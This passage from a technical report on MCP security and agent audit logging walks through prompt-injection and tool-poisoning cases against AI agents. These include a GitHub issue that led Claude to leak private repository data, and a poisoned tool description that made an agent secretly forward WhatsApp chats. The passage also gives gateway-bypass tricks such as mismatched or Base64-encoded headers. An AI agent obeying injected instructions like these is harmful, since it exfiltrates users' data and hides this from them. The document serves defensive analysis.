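Someone who controls the software that writes the log can also defeat the chain by rebuilding it. They change record 2, compute its new hash, e05b, copy that into record 3 and compute a new hash for record 3, perhaps 48f7. Every link is then correct, so the auditor can detect the change only by comparing the latest hash with a copy of the original, 2fa8, kept where that person can't alter it. The same copy would reveal that someone had deleted record 3. Checking the two remaining records would not, because, as *No Decision Without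 a Record* (2026) points out, a chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies.

If a company stores the latest hash elsewhere once an hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of records unnoticed. Storing it more often shortens that window but doesn't help with the file read that the software never logged, because the hash chain covers only logged events.

Designers of such logs state these limits fairly openly. *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that the software records events honestly, and says that its chain alone can't stop someone who controls the storage from recomputing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which stores its fingerprints on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. Hash chains are still worth having, because they make it harder for an intruder to remove a record later. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a working MCP extension that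 writes every decision to allow or refuse a tool call to such a chain. But only two of the existing approaches surveyed in *Auditable Agents* (2026) offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record.

Numbering events can reveal some missing records. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that separate components monitor each channel, such as the agent's tool calls, and number the events on it. If record 57 follows record 55, record 56 is missing. This works only on monitored channels, and only if each event gets its number when it happens. If the software numbers records as it saves them, an unsaved event leaves no gap.

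Software can also fail to write a record because it is overloaded or has lost its connection to the log. *No Decision Without a Record* observes that several published designs let the agent continue in that case. The alternative is to write the record before the tool call runs and refuse the call if the write fails. Agents then stop whenever the log is unavailable, which may be acceptable for refunds but less so for a hospital's urgent messages. Writing the record first would not have helped with Copilot if the record existed and lacked only the file's name, as Office 365 for IT Pros describes.

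### Finding entries that were never written

A company can look for missing log entries by creating harmless files with distinctive names, having an agent read them, and recording each read. It then checks whether each read appears in the log.

Datadog Security Labs used this method on Copilot Studio in August 2025 (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). Its researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for delayed entries, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain and found that four types were missing. Someone with editing rights could have opened the agent to anonymous users, turned off logging of its conversations and published it, all without an audit record of the changes.

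Microsoft fixed all four, and Datadog confirmed this in October, but in November two were missing again in Datadog's tests. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog still saw the events only some of the time. A company needs to repeat planted tests regularly because a supplier can change its service at any time.

The number of tests matters when a log loses entries at random. If the log misses 14 percent of accesses, 20 planted accesses still have about a 5 percent chance of all appearing (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a loss rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 tests. Variety matters more for a flaw like Copilot's, which 300 ordinary requests for a summary might never have triggered. A good set of tests would include requests without links, questions that draw on many files, files that the agent opens but doesn't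 use, and reads that the service refuses.

A tester should also check that an entry is really missing. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, sends Copilot one harmless prompt, then works through the reasons its text might not appear in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. Sometimes Purview has the text but the investigator lacks permission to read it.

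The company can also compare the agent's log with the log of the service it uses. If the customer database shows that the support agent's account read order A-2210 and the agent's log has no matching tool call, either the agent's log is incomplete or someone else used the account. If a call appears only in the agent's log, the service may not log that kind of access, or the call may never have reached it. The request numbers from the earlier trace example would make the matching exact. The company should download the service's full log for the period, because a filtered search can leave entries out. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue signed receipts for agents' actions, and warns that a log's operator could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist.

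Comparing two logs is useful only if different software writes them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the software's own log exposed none. Copilot's customers had little to compare because its file reads produced no separate `FileAccessed` events. Microsoft also keeps a record of Copilot conversations in each user's mailbox, and after the fix Office 365 for IT Pros found the list of consulted files there too. But that record also depends on Copilot's own reporting, so the same fault could affect both the mailbox record and the audit log.

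A company can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from both the agent's log and the service's log. Suppose the agent's log contains 80 actions, the service's log contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The agent's log then contains 48 of the service's 60, or 80 percent. If it also contains 80 percent of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92, so about eight actions are in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. The estimate is too low if the same failure tends to remove an action from both logs.

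*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested the idea on a system that loses log entries by itself. With two activity logs alone, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of what the actions left behind raised that to 269. This is promising for actions that change something, such as creating a file or issuing a refund. Reading a document usually leaves nothing behind, so the method would be much less help with a flaw like Copilot's.

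## GitHub, WhatsApp and postmark-mcp: attacks through MCP servers

The Copilot flaw kept file reads out of the audit log. In three cases from 2025, by contrast, a company could have logged every tool call and still lost its data, because the agent had permission to make each call. MCP adds two openings for such attacks. First, the model reads the tool descriptions and results of every connected server, so text from one server can influence calls to another. Second, anyone can publish a server, and employees can install it with one command and give it access to their email.

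The GitHub and WhatsApp attacks are demonstrations by Invariant Labs, a security company that sells defences against such attacks. Postmark-mcp is a malicious package that people installed.

### GitHub: a stranger's text and the owner's access

Programmers use GitHub to store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes on the user's behalf.

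Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers filed an issue on the game, complaining that its author was not widely recognised and asking for a chapter about the author based on the README files in all of the author's repositories. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude desktop app, to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the issue, opened the private repositories and created a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. Anyone could read the private information in it, which included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

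The owner trusted GitHub's server, which worked as intended. The stranger's text entered the conversation as a tool result, and private data then leaked through a public pull request. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta". Vetting the server more carefully would not have helped, because its tools were neither malicious nor compromised. The NSA retells the case as one of "malicious or compromised tools" with overly broad access, but only the part about access is accurate.

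By default, the desktop app asks users to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A gateway in front of the GitHub server could have recorded the whole attack, including the text of the issue and the salary in the pull request. But if it checked calls one at a time, it would have allowed them all, because the owner may read the private repositories and write to the public one. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that compares calls and limits an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, Claude could have read the issue, but the gateway would have refused its first attempt to open a private repository.

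The rule also blocks ordinary work, such as copying a fix between two repositories. It leaves the open repository exposed, since instructions in an issue could still lead the agent to change that repository's code. A more precise rule would block writes to public repositories only after the agent has read a private one, but the gateway would have to track where data came from. A simpler option is to give the agent a token that grants access only to the repository it needs.

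In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This closes a common way to steal credentials. But the scan would probably have let this pull request through, because a salary does not look like a credential.

### WhatsApp: one server's description changes another server's calls

The second demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), connects an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a server run by the attacker. The attacker's server offers one tool, which returns a random fact of the day. The user sees a harmless description and approves the tool.

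When the server starts for the second time, it sends a different description of the same tool, which now contains instructions for the model. Whenever the model sends a WhatsApp message, it must change the recipient to a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy, and append the results of any earlier listing of the user's chats. According to the description, messages will otherwise fail, and the model should not bother the user with such details.

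The next time the user asks the agent to send a message, the agent sends it to the attacker along with the chat history. It does this through the trusted WhatsApp server and never calls the fact tool. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, would not prevent this, because the server only supplies a description.

The researchers tested this in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which asked the user to confirm the message. The confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the word "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right, and the window had no visible scrollbar. User approval gives little protection if the user sees only part of the call.

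Giving each server its own client did not prevent this, because the model's context still contained the tool descriptions from both servers. If both servers had been behind a gateway, its record of tool calls would have contained one odd message to an unknown number and no calls to the attacker's server. An investigator might have blamed the WhatsApp server or the employee. The evidence is in the attacker's reply to `tools/list`, the request that fetches tool descriptions, so a gateway has to log those replies as well as the calls.

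Invariant Labs had introduced the term "tool poisoning" six days earlier in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which calls a change after approval a "rug pull". More than a year later, the NSA found that a trusted server can still often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and that users often don't learn of the change.

The researchers also made the attack work without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message that the agent would read when it listed recent chats. Their original text failed, so they began the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record, which made the rest seem to lie outside the message. The agent then leaked the victim's contacts. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions, which would explain why this version was harder.

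### Pinning a tool definition

A client or gateway can detect a changed description by pinning the approved one. When someone approves a tool, the software stores a hash of its name, description and input format, and checks it each time the server sends its tool list. If the hash no longer matches, the software withholds the tool until someone has reviewed it. The software must keep the new description from the model, not just block calls to the tool, because the WhatsApp attack works without calling it.

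Pinning helps only if the first description was safe. If it contains a hostile instruction that nobody notices, the software will treat the hostile version as the approved one. Legitimate servers also update their descriptions, and a reviewer who sees fifty harmless changes a week may start approving them unread.

The comparison also has to continue across sessions. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested public servers for such changes by requesting the tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call, and comparing hashes. That test would miss the WhatsApp attack, in which the description changes only at the second launch. It also does not count changes that the server announces with MCP's standard notification, although an attacker can send that notification too.

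Pinning tool definitions would not have stopped the version that used an ordinary WhatsApp message, because no definition changed. If the agent could message only people in the user's address book, and the attacker was not among them, both versions would have failed, however the attacker influenced the model. Limiting each role to the tools it needs would also have kept a trivia tool out of sessions that handle private messages.

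### postmark-mcp: an email tool that copied its author

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software, such as invoices and password resets. In 2025, a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that reported the attack, found that the developer had taken the code from Postmark's GitHub repository. The package worked normally through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email it sent.

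ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Nine days later, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed it as malicious in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). After Koi contacted the developer, they deleted the package from npm, but copies already on people's computers kept working.

Users trusted the postmark-mcp package because it carried Postmark's name. Postmark states that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm, so a careful user who looked there would have found no official version to compare it with.

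If the mail server in the refund example had been postmark-mcp, the agent would have sent it a correct call, with the customer's address and the $84 confirmation. The server would have added the second recipient after receiving the call, then reported success, so neither the model nor the employee would have seen any sign of the change.

Moving the server behind the gateway would not have helped either. The gateway would have logged the customer's address and found that it matched the order. Blocking the attacker's domain on the company network would also have failed, because Postmark delivers the extra copy and the laptop never contacts the attacker. The extra recipient would appear in Postmark's records, and Koi advises users to search their email logs for it.

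Nobody has established how much email the developer received. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day by assuming that 20 percent of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi acknowledges that this is a guess. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. Download counts can include automated copies and security scans.

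A company could have avoided the backdoor by pinning the exact package version and a hash of its files. Its computers would have stayed on 1.0.15 until someone reviewed 1.0.16. By Koi's account, the added line was the only change, so the tool definition would have looked the same and the reviewer would have had to read the code to find the backdoor. Customers cannot pin a remote server's code this way, because the operator can replace it at any time.

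A registry of approved servers can help, depending on what the approval covers. The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, reviewing their code and enrolling approved servers in a registry for internal use. An entry that fixed the publisher, version and file hash would have excluded the backdoored version of postmark-mcp, which approval by name alone would have allowed. A listing in a public registry is weaker evidence of safety. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that nine of eleven MCP registries accepted the researchers' test entry.

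### Signed admission and versioned contracts

Metere, who works for a company that sells secured agent software, proposes checking a server before an agent connects to it. The server publishes a short signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The agent's host accepts the server only if the statement is signed with a key trusted by the company using the agent, and if the stated sensitivity level is high enough for the data. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. If the Gmail server offers a tool that deletes every message, the agent can't use it unless the company has put it on the list.

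In tests, a language model invented 27,025 different names to get past that list, and the host refused them all. Because the host accepts only exact matches, this mainly confirms that the comparison works. Deciding which servers should get a signature is harder. Public servers don't publish these statements yet, so Metere's company signed its own entry for Google's Gmail server. For now, admission mostly records the customer's own decision about a server, so its reliability depends on how well the customer reviewed that server.

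Metere states that admission does not detect a tool that changes later. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) addresses part of that problem with a contract for each tool. The contract records the approved versions, required permissions, input format and whether the tool may read, write or delete. The program compares each call with the contract, so a call to close a ticket fails if the contract only covers creating tickets.

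Gupta's program caught all 35 unsafe cases in a constructed test, though three of them led only to a warning. Checking only the input format caught eight. The program blocked none of the ten safe cases, but ten are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. The contract check also relies on accurate information about each call. If that information omits the side effects, the program skips the check. Gupta acknowledges that a tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp.

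The checks therefore cover different attacks:

| Check | GitHub issue | Changed WhatsApp-related description | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the tool definition | No | Yes | No |
| Hash of the server's code | No | No, if the same code contains both descriptions | Yes |
| Signed admission | No | Only if nobody has admitted the attacker's server | Only if admission covers the exact version |
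| Contract for the trusted tool's calls | No | No, if any phone number is a valid recipient | No |
| Rule on the call itself | One repository per session | Known contacts only | No, because the server adds the recipient afterwards |

The GitHub attack gets past any check on the server, because GitHub's server was exactly what the owner had approved, while postmark-mcp gets past any check on the call. A company that can afford only two of these controls would do better to choose one that checks servers and one that checks calls than two that check servers.

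### Local servers run code as the user

A local MCP server normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so it can often read that person's files, saved passwords and access keys, even if its tool descriptions don't mention them. Even a server with no malicious code can expose these to other programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a WhatsApp server whose local component, before version 0.2.1, accepted requests without authentication. Any program running under the same user account could send WhatsApp messages through it and read the user's files.

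The tools for building servers have had similar problems. The MCP Inspector, an official program for testing servers, has a browser interface and a proxy that starts local servers. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that the proxy did not authenticate requests before version 0.14.1, so anyone who could reach it could make it run commands.

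Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25442 · Unknown · Mcp Inspector* describes how a malicious website could exploit a browser flaw to send requests to the Inspector's proxy on a developer's machine. The developer only had to visit the site for the attacker to run code on that machine. The Inspector vulnerability scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Tenable, whose researchers found it, counted more than 38,000 downloads of the Inspector a week, which indicates how widely developers used the program but not how many were attacked.

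According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and a second, independent one on 18 April. The public vulnerability record followed on 13 June. A company that had pinned an older version of the Inspector to guard against malicious updates would have had to change the pinned version to get the fix. Companies that pin versions therefore need someone to follow security advisories.

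#### The dispute over launching servers

OX Security's April 2026 report shows that when a client starts a local server, MCP's official developer kits run whatever command and arguments they receive. If the command deletes files instead of starting a server, the kit returns an error, but only after the files are gone.

This is harmless when the developer has written the command into the program, but dangerous when an outsider can supply it. OX Security found several products that allowed this. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its servers also accepted a local launch command. The researchers ran a command on Letta's production servers by altering a request on its way there. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, and that token was enough to submit a launch command.

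In Windsurf, an AI code editor, the attack began when a user copied a prompt from a malicious website. Hidden instructions from the site led the agent to add a server to its own configuration file, and Windsurf started that server without asking for approval. OX Security calls this "zero-click", although the user has to copy the prompt.

OX Security reports more than 150 million downloads and estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable, but the downloads include many programs in which no outsider can choose the command. Its individual findings are firmer, since its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten vulnerable products with official identifiers. Two of the products share an identifier, and three of the ten had patches at publication.

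OX Security asked Anthropic to change the developer kits. Anthropic declined, replying that "this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The makers of FastMCP, another kit, also said starting a program was the intended behaviour. LangChain, whose software builds on the official kit, said application authors must check untrusted input themselves.

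MCP's maintainers have been open about the risk. Notes from their 31 March 2026 meeting, quoted by the security company Cantina, describe the local connection method as "arbitrary local binary execution". According to Model Context Protocol, the project's security policy lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. The protocol does require clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command, warn that it is potentially dangerous and get the user's approval.

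The maintainers are right that a client must run a command to start a local program, and that the developer is in a better position than the kit to check where the command came from. Whether the kit should make mistakes so easy is a separate question. OX Security proposed an option whose name would warn developers that they were allowing unsafe commands. The option wouldn't stop a developer determined to allow them, but it would take little work to add and would make the risk obvious in a code review.

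It also proposes a list of permitted commands, but a safe list has to fix the arguments as well as the program's name. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had a list of permitted commands. The researchers got past it by using npx, a permitted program for running JavaScript packages, with an option that makes it run any other command.

These local launches would not normally pass through a gateway. Even if the company routes the server's later tool calls through one, the command has already run. OX Security advises running MCP software in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious command can reach but would not help against the tool description in the WhatsApp attack.

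### How common are the weaknesses?

Several surveys from 2026 count flaws in MCP servers, but none counts attacks. A flaw in a server's code may be hard to reach, and even if it is easy to reach, attackers may never have tried to exploit it.

Padilla contacted live servers on the internet, whereas *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed source code with the help of language models. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started from flaws others had already reported.

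| Survey | Sample | Result | Check for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 640 live servers confirmed in July 2026, 414 tested | 68 reportable vulnerabilities | Manual review of high-confidence findings; working proof for serious ones |
| Zha and colleagues | Code of 10,121 servers, collected April to July 2025 | 27,123 reports of possible flaws | Analysts reproduced 124 of 150 sampled reports |
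| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 119 public vulnerability records | 24 concerned MCP | Three filtering stages |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 116 public records, plus advisories and issues from 100 projects | 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers | Two authors screened the public records |

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all were open to everyone. In the largest of Padilla's four scans, 106 of 464 servers, about 23 percent, offered tools to callers without credentials. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, so the tested group probably contains too few well-protected servers. It also contains no local servers. The 91.8 percent figure therefore should not be applied to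 MCP servers in general.

Padilla lists 47 servers with tool-poisoning findings, but not all of them were necessarily malicious. One of the tests sends a server an invented tool definition and checks whether it appears in later replies. A carelessly built server would fail this test even if it wasn't malicious.

Zha and colleagues confirmed about 83 percent of their sampled reports by reproducing the effect in an isolated machine. They couldn't test some of the rest because a required service was unavailable. On the same 100 servers, Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, produced 141 reports, of which they confirmed 27. A company that runs a general scanner over its MCP servers can therefore expect most of the alarms to be false. Some of the 27,123 reports are repeats, and Zha and colleagues do not claim to know how many separate defects they represent.

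*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* collected 119 public vulnerability records but kept only 24 after filtering, partly because a search for "MCP" also returns records where it stands for something else. Most of the 24 were critical or high in severity, and the common types were long-known flaws, such as those that let an attacker run commands or read files outside the permitted folder. These are programming errors that ordinary code review and patching can fix, unlike the GitHub attack, which exploited no error in the server.

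Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as the command to delete files. An attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command into a script and the second to run it. The second call contains only the script's name, so the filter finds nothing to reject. The analysts confirmed 19 such combinations across nine of the 100 servers they sampled. In follow-up tests, they called only the last tool in each combination, and all 19 attacks failed. A gateway that searches each call for forbidden commands could miss the same attack unless it also inspects what the agent writes to files.

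## The July 2026 revision of MCP: what a gateway can see and check

The attacks of 2025 all took place under earlier versions of MCP. On 28 July 2026, the protocol's maintainers published a version that changes what a gateway sees when an agent calls a remote tool. They mainly wanted to let MCP servers run on ordinary web infrastructure, but they also announced that gateways can now "route and authorize on headers directly". Routing on headers works well, but authorizing on headers alone is risky, and the proposal that introduced them contains a warning against it.

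### One tool call, before and after

In the previous version, from November 2025, a client had to introduce itself before it could look up order A-1093. Model Context Protocol (2026) compares the two versions in its announcement of the release candidate. For the refund, the old version would start like this, leaving out a few standard headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "initialize",
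 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "refund-helper", "version": "1.0"},
            "capabilities": {}, "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The server replied with a session identifier, and the client attached it to every later request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Mcp-Session-Id: 1f40c7

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1093"}}}
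```

In the July version, the client needs only one request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_order
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1093"},
  "_meta": {
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "refund-helper", "version": "1.0"},
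   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
   "traceparent": "00-5f0c2a9e4b7d4183a6e19c30d2f8b754-91b3e07ad45c268f-01"}}}
```

Each request's `_meta` object now carries the information that the client used to send once, in the handshake. Under the old version, a gateway had to store the handshake to identify which program was calling `get_order`. A company running several copies of the gateway had to share the stored handshakes among them or route each client to the same copy every time. Now any copy can check any request without a stored handshake.

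Gateways could use the session identifier to group the calls that one client made to one server. They need such a grouping to enforce the rule of one repository per session, which Invariant Labs proposed after the GitHub attack. They now have to group calls by other information, such as the user's token or the trace identifier.

### When the headers and the body disagree

The new headers repeat information from the body, so a client can send a header that contradicts the body. Suppose support agents are allowed to call `get_order` but not `delete_order`, and the gateway checks only `Mcp-Name`. A compromised agent sends a request with `get_order` in the header and `delete_order` in the body. The gateway lets the request through and logs a `get_order` call, but the server reads the body and deletes the order.

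To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires every server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If they differ, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. A gateway that checks only headers therefore relies on the server behind it to compare them with the body.

Older servers don't make this comparison, and even a server that supports the new version may skip it for some requests. An MCP server from pgEdge, a database company, accepts both versions but checks headers only on requests in the new one, according to its documentation. An attacker could mark the `delete_order` request as using the old version, add a misleading `Mcp-Name` header, and get past both the gateway and the server.

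Model Context Protocol therefore advises gateways that apply rules to these headers to check the version header first and reject requests whose version is older or missing. The client writes the version header too, so this check works only in front of servers that enforce the new rules. The check also has to cover every route. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives a sample gateway configuration that checks the version on a route for European regions, but a request without the region header goes to a default route that has no check. This gap matters even though Körbächer calls the version rule illustrative, because people copy sample configurations.

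Encoding creates another gap. HTTP headers can't safely carry every character, so clients put values such as "São Paulo" into Base64, an encoding that uses only plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Körbächer warns that a gateway rule misses such values unless it decodes them first. An attacker can exploit this deliberately. In the test cases of Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), a server accepts the encoded form of "Hello", which didn't need encoding. A client could thus send this header:

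```http
Mcp-Name: =?base64?ZGVsZXRlX29yZGVy?=
```

The text decodes to `delete_order`. A gateway that only looks for the literal name would let the request through. The server would then decode the text, find that it matches the body, and run the tool. A gateway with a list of permitted tools would refuse the request, because the encoded text is not on the list.

Even an accurate header doesn't show that the caller is entitled to access what the header names. The header proposal lets a server mark some of its tools' arguments, such as the customer account to query, and the client must then copy their values into headers. The model picks those values, and a prompt injection can influence the model. The proposal therefore forbids gateways and servers from trusting the values in security decisions, and requires them to check an account number against the user's actual permissions. A gateway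 can safely refuse a call because of its header, but it needs better evidence to allow one.

Headers are most useful for counting calls. A gateway could limit each employee to ten `get_order` calls a minute, using the tool name in the header and the identity in the token. With that limit, the request for fifty orders in the injected ticket would have returned only ten in the first minute, and the gateway would have logged the refusals. Körbächer gives the example of a limit of ten database queries per customer per minute. Security teams often went without this limit because the gateway had to parse every message to enforce it. The gateway must still decrypt the traffic, since HTTPS encrypts headers as well as bodies.

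### What a gateway still has to read in the body

To enforce the rule that a refund email may go only to the address on the order, a gateway needs the recipient, which is an argument in the body. The mail server could mark that argument for the client to copy into a header, but the proposal advises servers not to mark personal data. The gateway also needs the body to keep a useful audit record, because the NSA wants the exact parameters of every call. Inspecting what the tool returned also requires the body.

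The message body can also carry three trace fields in `_meta`, whose names the revision fixes. The most important is `traceparent`. In the example above, its long middle part is the trace identifier, and the next part identifies the agent's current span. Fixed names let OpenTelemetry tools from different suppliers connect their records, and because the fields are part of the message, they also work for local servers. But the protocol only documents the fields, so a client can leave them out or send a false identifier, which would attach its calls to somebody else's trace.

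The revision also deprecates Logging, an MCP feature that *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes as log messages sent from the server to the client. The server controlled their content, so they helped with debugging but couldn't serve as an audit log of what a malicious server had done. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a server may now send these messages only for requests that enable them. A gateway that used to collect them may therefore stop receiving any. The feature could be removed as early as July 2027. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for local servers, standard error output.

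Tool lists now come with an expiry time and a label, "public" or "private", that determines whether a gateway may share a stored copy among users. Storing copies saves traffic, but a client may keep calling a withdrawn tool until its copy of the list expires, so the gateway has to refuse the call as well as remove the tool from the list. As Körbächer points out, a poisoned description in a shared copy reaches every client until the copy expires. If a private list is wrongly labelled "public", one customer can also see another's tools. A gateway that pins tool definitions would catch a changed description before sharing it.

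### One login, step by step

The revision also tightens the way a client gets permission to use a remote server. Suppose the order server requires a login. In the ordinary flow set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the following happens:

1. The client calls the order server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorization server, the system that issues tokens for it.
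2. The client fetches the authorization server's details and notes its exact name, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself with a web address. The authorization server fetches a client metadata document from that address, which lists the client's name and the addresses to which a login may return.
4. The client opens the employee's browser at the login page and names the order server as the one it wants to use. The employee signs in and approves.
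5. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code and, usually, the name of the issuer. The client compares this name with the one it noted, character by character, and stops if they differ.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token that is valid only for the order server.
7. The client repeats its call with the token, which it must include in every request from then on. The order server checks that the token was meant for it.

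The comparison in step 5 became mandatory in July. It prevents a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that this and the other changes are established OAuth practice. They matter more for MCP because one client may deal with many servers, each with its own authorization server. The protection is still incomplete, because the client may proceed if an authorization server doesn't send its name and never announced that it would. The maintainers expect a later version to require the name.

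Client metadata documents, in step 3, existed before July but are now the preferred way to identify a client. The revision deprecates the older method, in which each client registered itself with every authorization server. The documents identify a client by a web address that its maker controls, which gives an investigator better evidence of which program logged in than a name the program supplied when it registered.

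### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

The ordinary flow leaves the decision to each employee, who may connect a personal account by mistake. Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system (such as Okta) that staff use to sign in to work applications. This optional extension to the Model Context Protocol was declared stable in June 2026.

With the extension, the employee signs in once, to the agent's host application. When the agent needs the order server, the client asks the identity provider for a short-lived signed statement that this employee may reach this server through this client. The identity provider applies the company's rules, such as "support staff only", and issues the statement only if they allow access. The client then presents the statement to the order server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token,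 without the employee seeing an approval screen.

This helps with enforcement and logging because one system decides who may connect to what and records each decision. The token also identifies the employee, so the order server can log a person instead of a shared account. But the security depends on how carefully the authorization server checks the statement, including whether it has been used before. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the documentation for the official Python kit, warns developers that the kit leaves these checks to them.

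Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that revoking an employee's access takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients", which is true of new tokens. A token that the client already holds may keep working until it expires, which takes five minutes in the Python kit's sample code. A gateway that caches which tokens are valid, to avoid checking each time, can also keep accepting a token after access is revoked.

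The extension controls connections, not individual actions. According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026), it doesn't inspect traffic after the client has its token. It could keep the support agent out of the payroll server, but it would not detect the agent opening fifty orders. Adoption at launch was limited to one identity provider, Okta, and seven servers, including Atlassian's and Figma's. The underlying OAuth method, described in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), was still a draft in March.

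### The NSA's complaints, two months later

The NSA wrote its guidance in May 2026 about the November 2025 version. Its central criticism is that the security of MCP depends on the discipline of implementers and not on guarantees in the protocol. The revision resolves some of the individual complaints:

| NSA complaint | What the July revision does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can hijack sessions | Removes protocol sessions | Answered, unless a server builds its own sessions badly |
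| Servers can make requests of clients, which creates poorly traced attack paths | Lets a server ask for input only in reply to a client's request | Mostly answered |
| Authorization is optional | Keeps it optional | Remains |
| Clients and servers don't exchange roles when they connect | Adds no role exchange; the optional enterprise extension can apply a company's groups and roles | Left to implementers |
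| A trusted server can change its tools or data access without new approval | Tells clients when to refresh a tool list, but doesn't require approval of changes | Remains |
| No required expiry or revocation of tokens | Ties a client's credentials to one issuer, but sets no lifetimes | Left to implementers |
| Many implementations keep poor logs or none | Standardizes trace fields, but requires no audit log | Left to implementers |
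| Nothing in the protocol stops repeated or replayed requests | Tells clients to resend a request after a broken connection | Remains |
| Messages carry no signatures | Adds none | Remains |

Repeated requests may become a more visible problem. Suppose the mail server sends the refund confirmation, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. Under the new rules the old request is lost, and the client must send it again with a new number. The customer gets two emails, and the gateway logs two separate calls. The duplicate is a nuisance here, but it would be expensive if the call made a payment. Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS* notes that the new design doesn't make such actions safe to retry. The server itself has to recognize a repeat, for example from an identifier that the agent includes in both calls.

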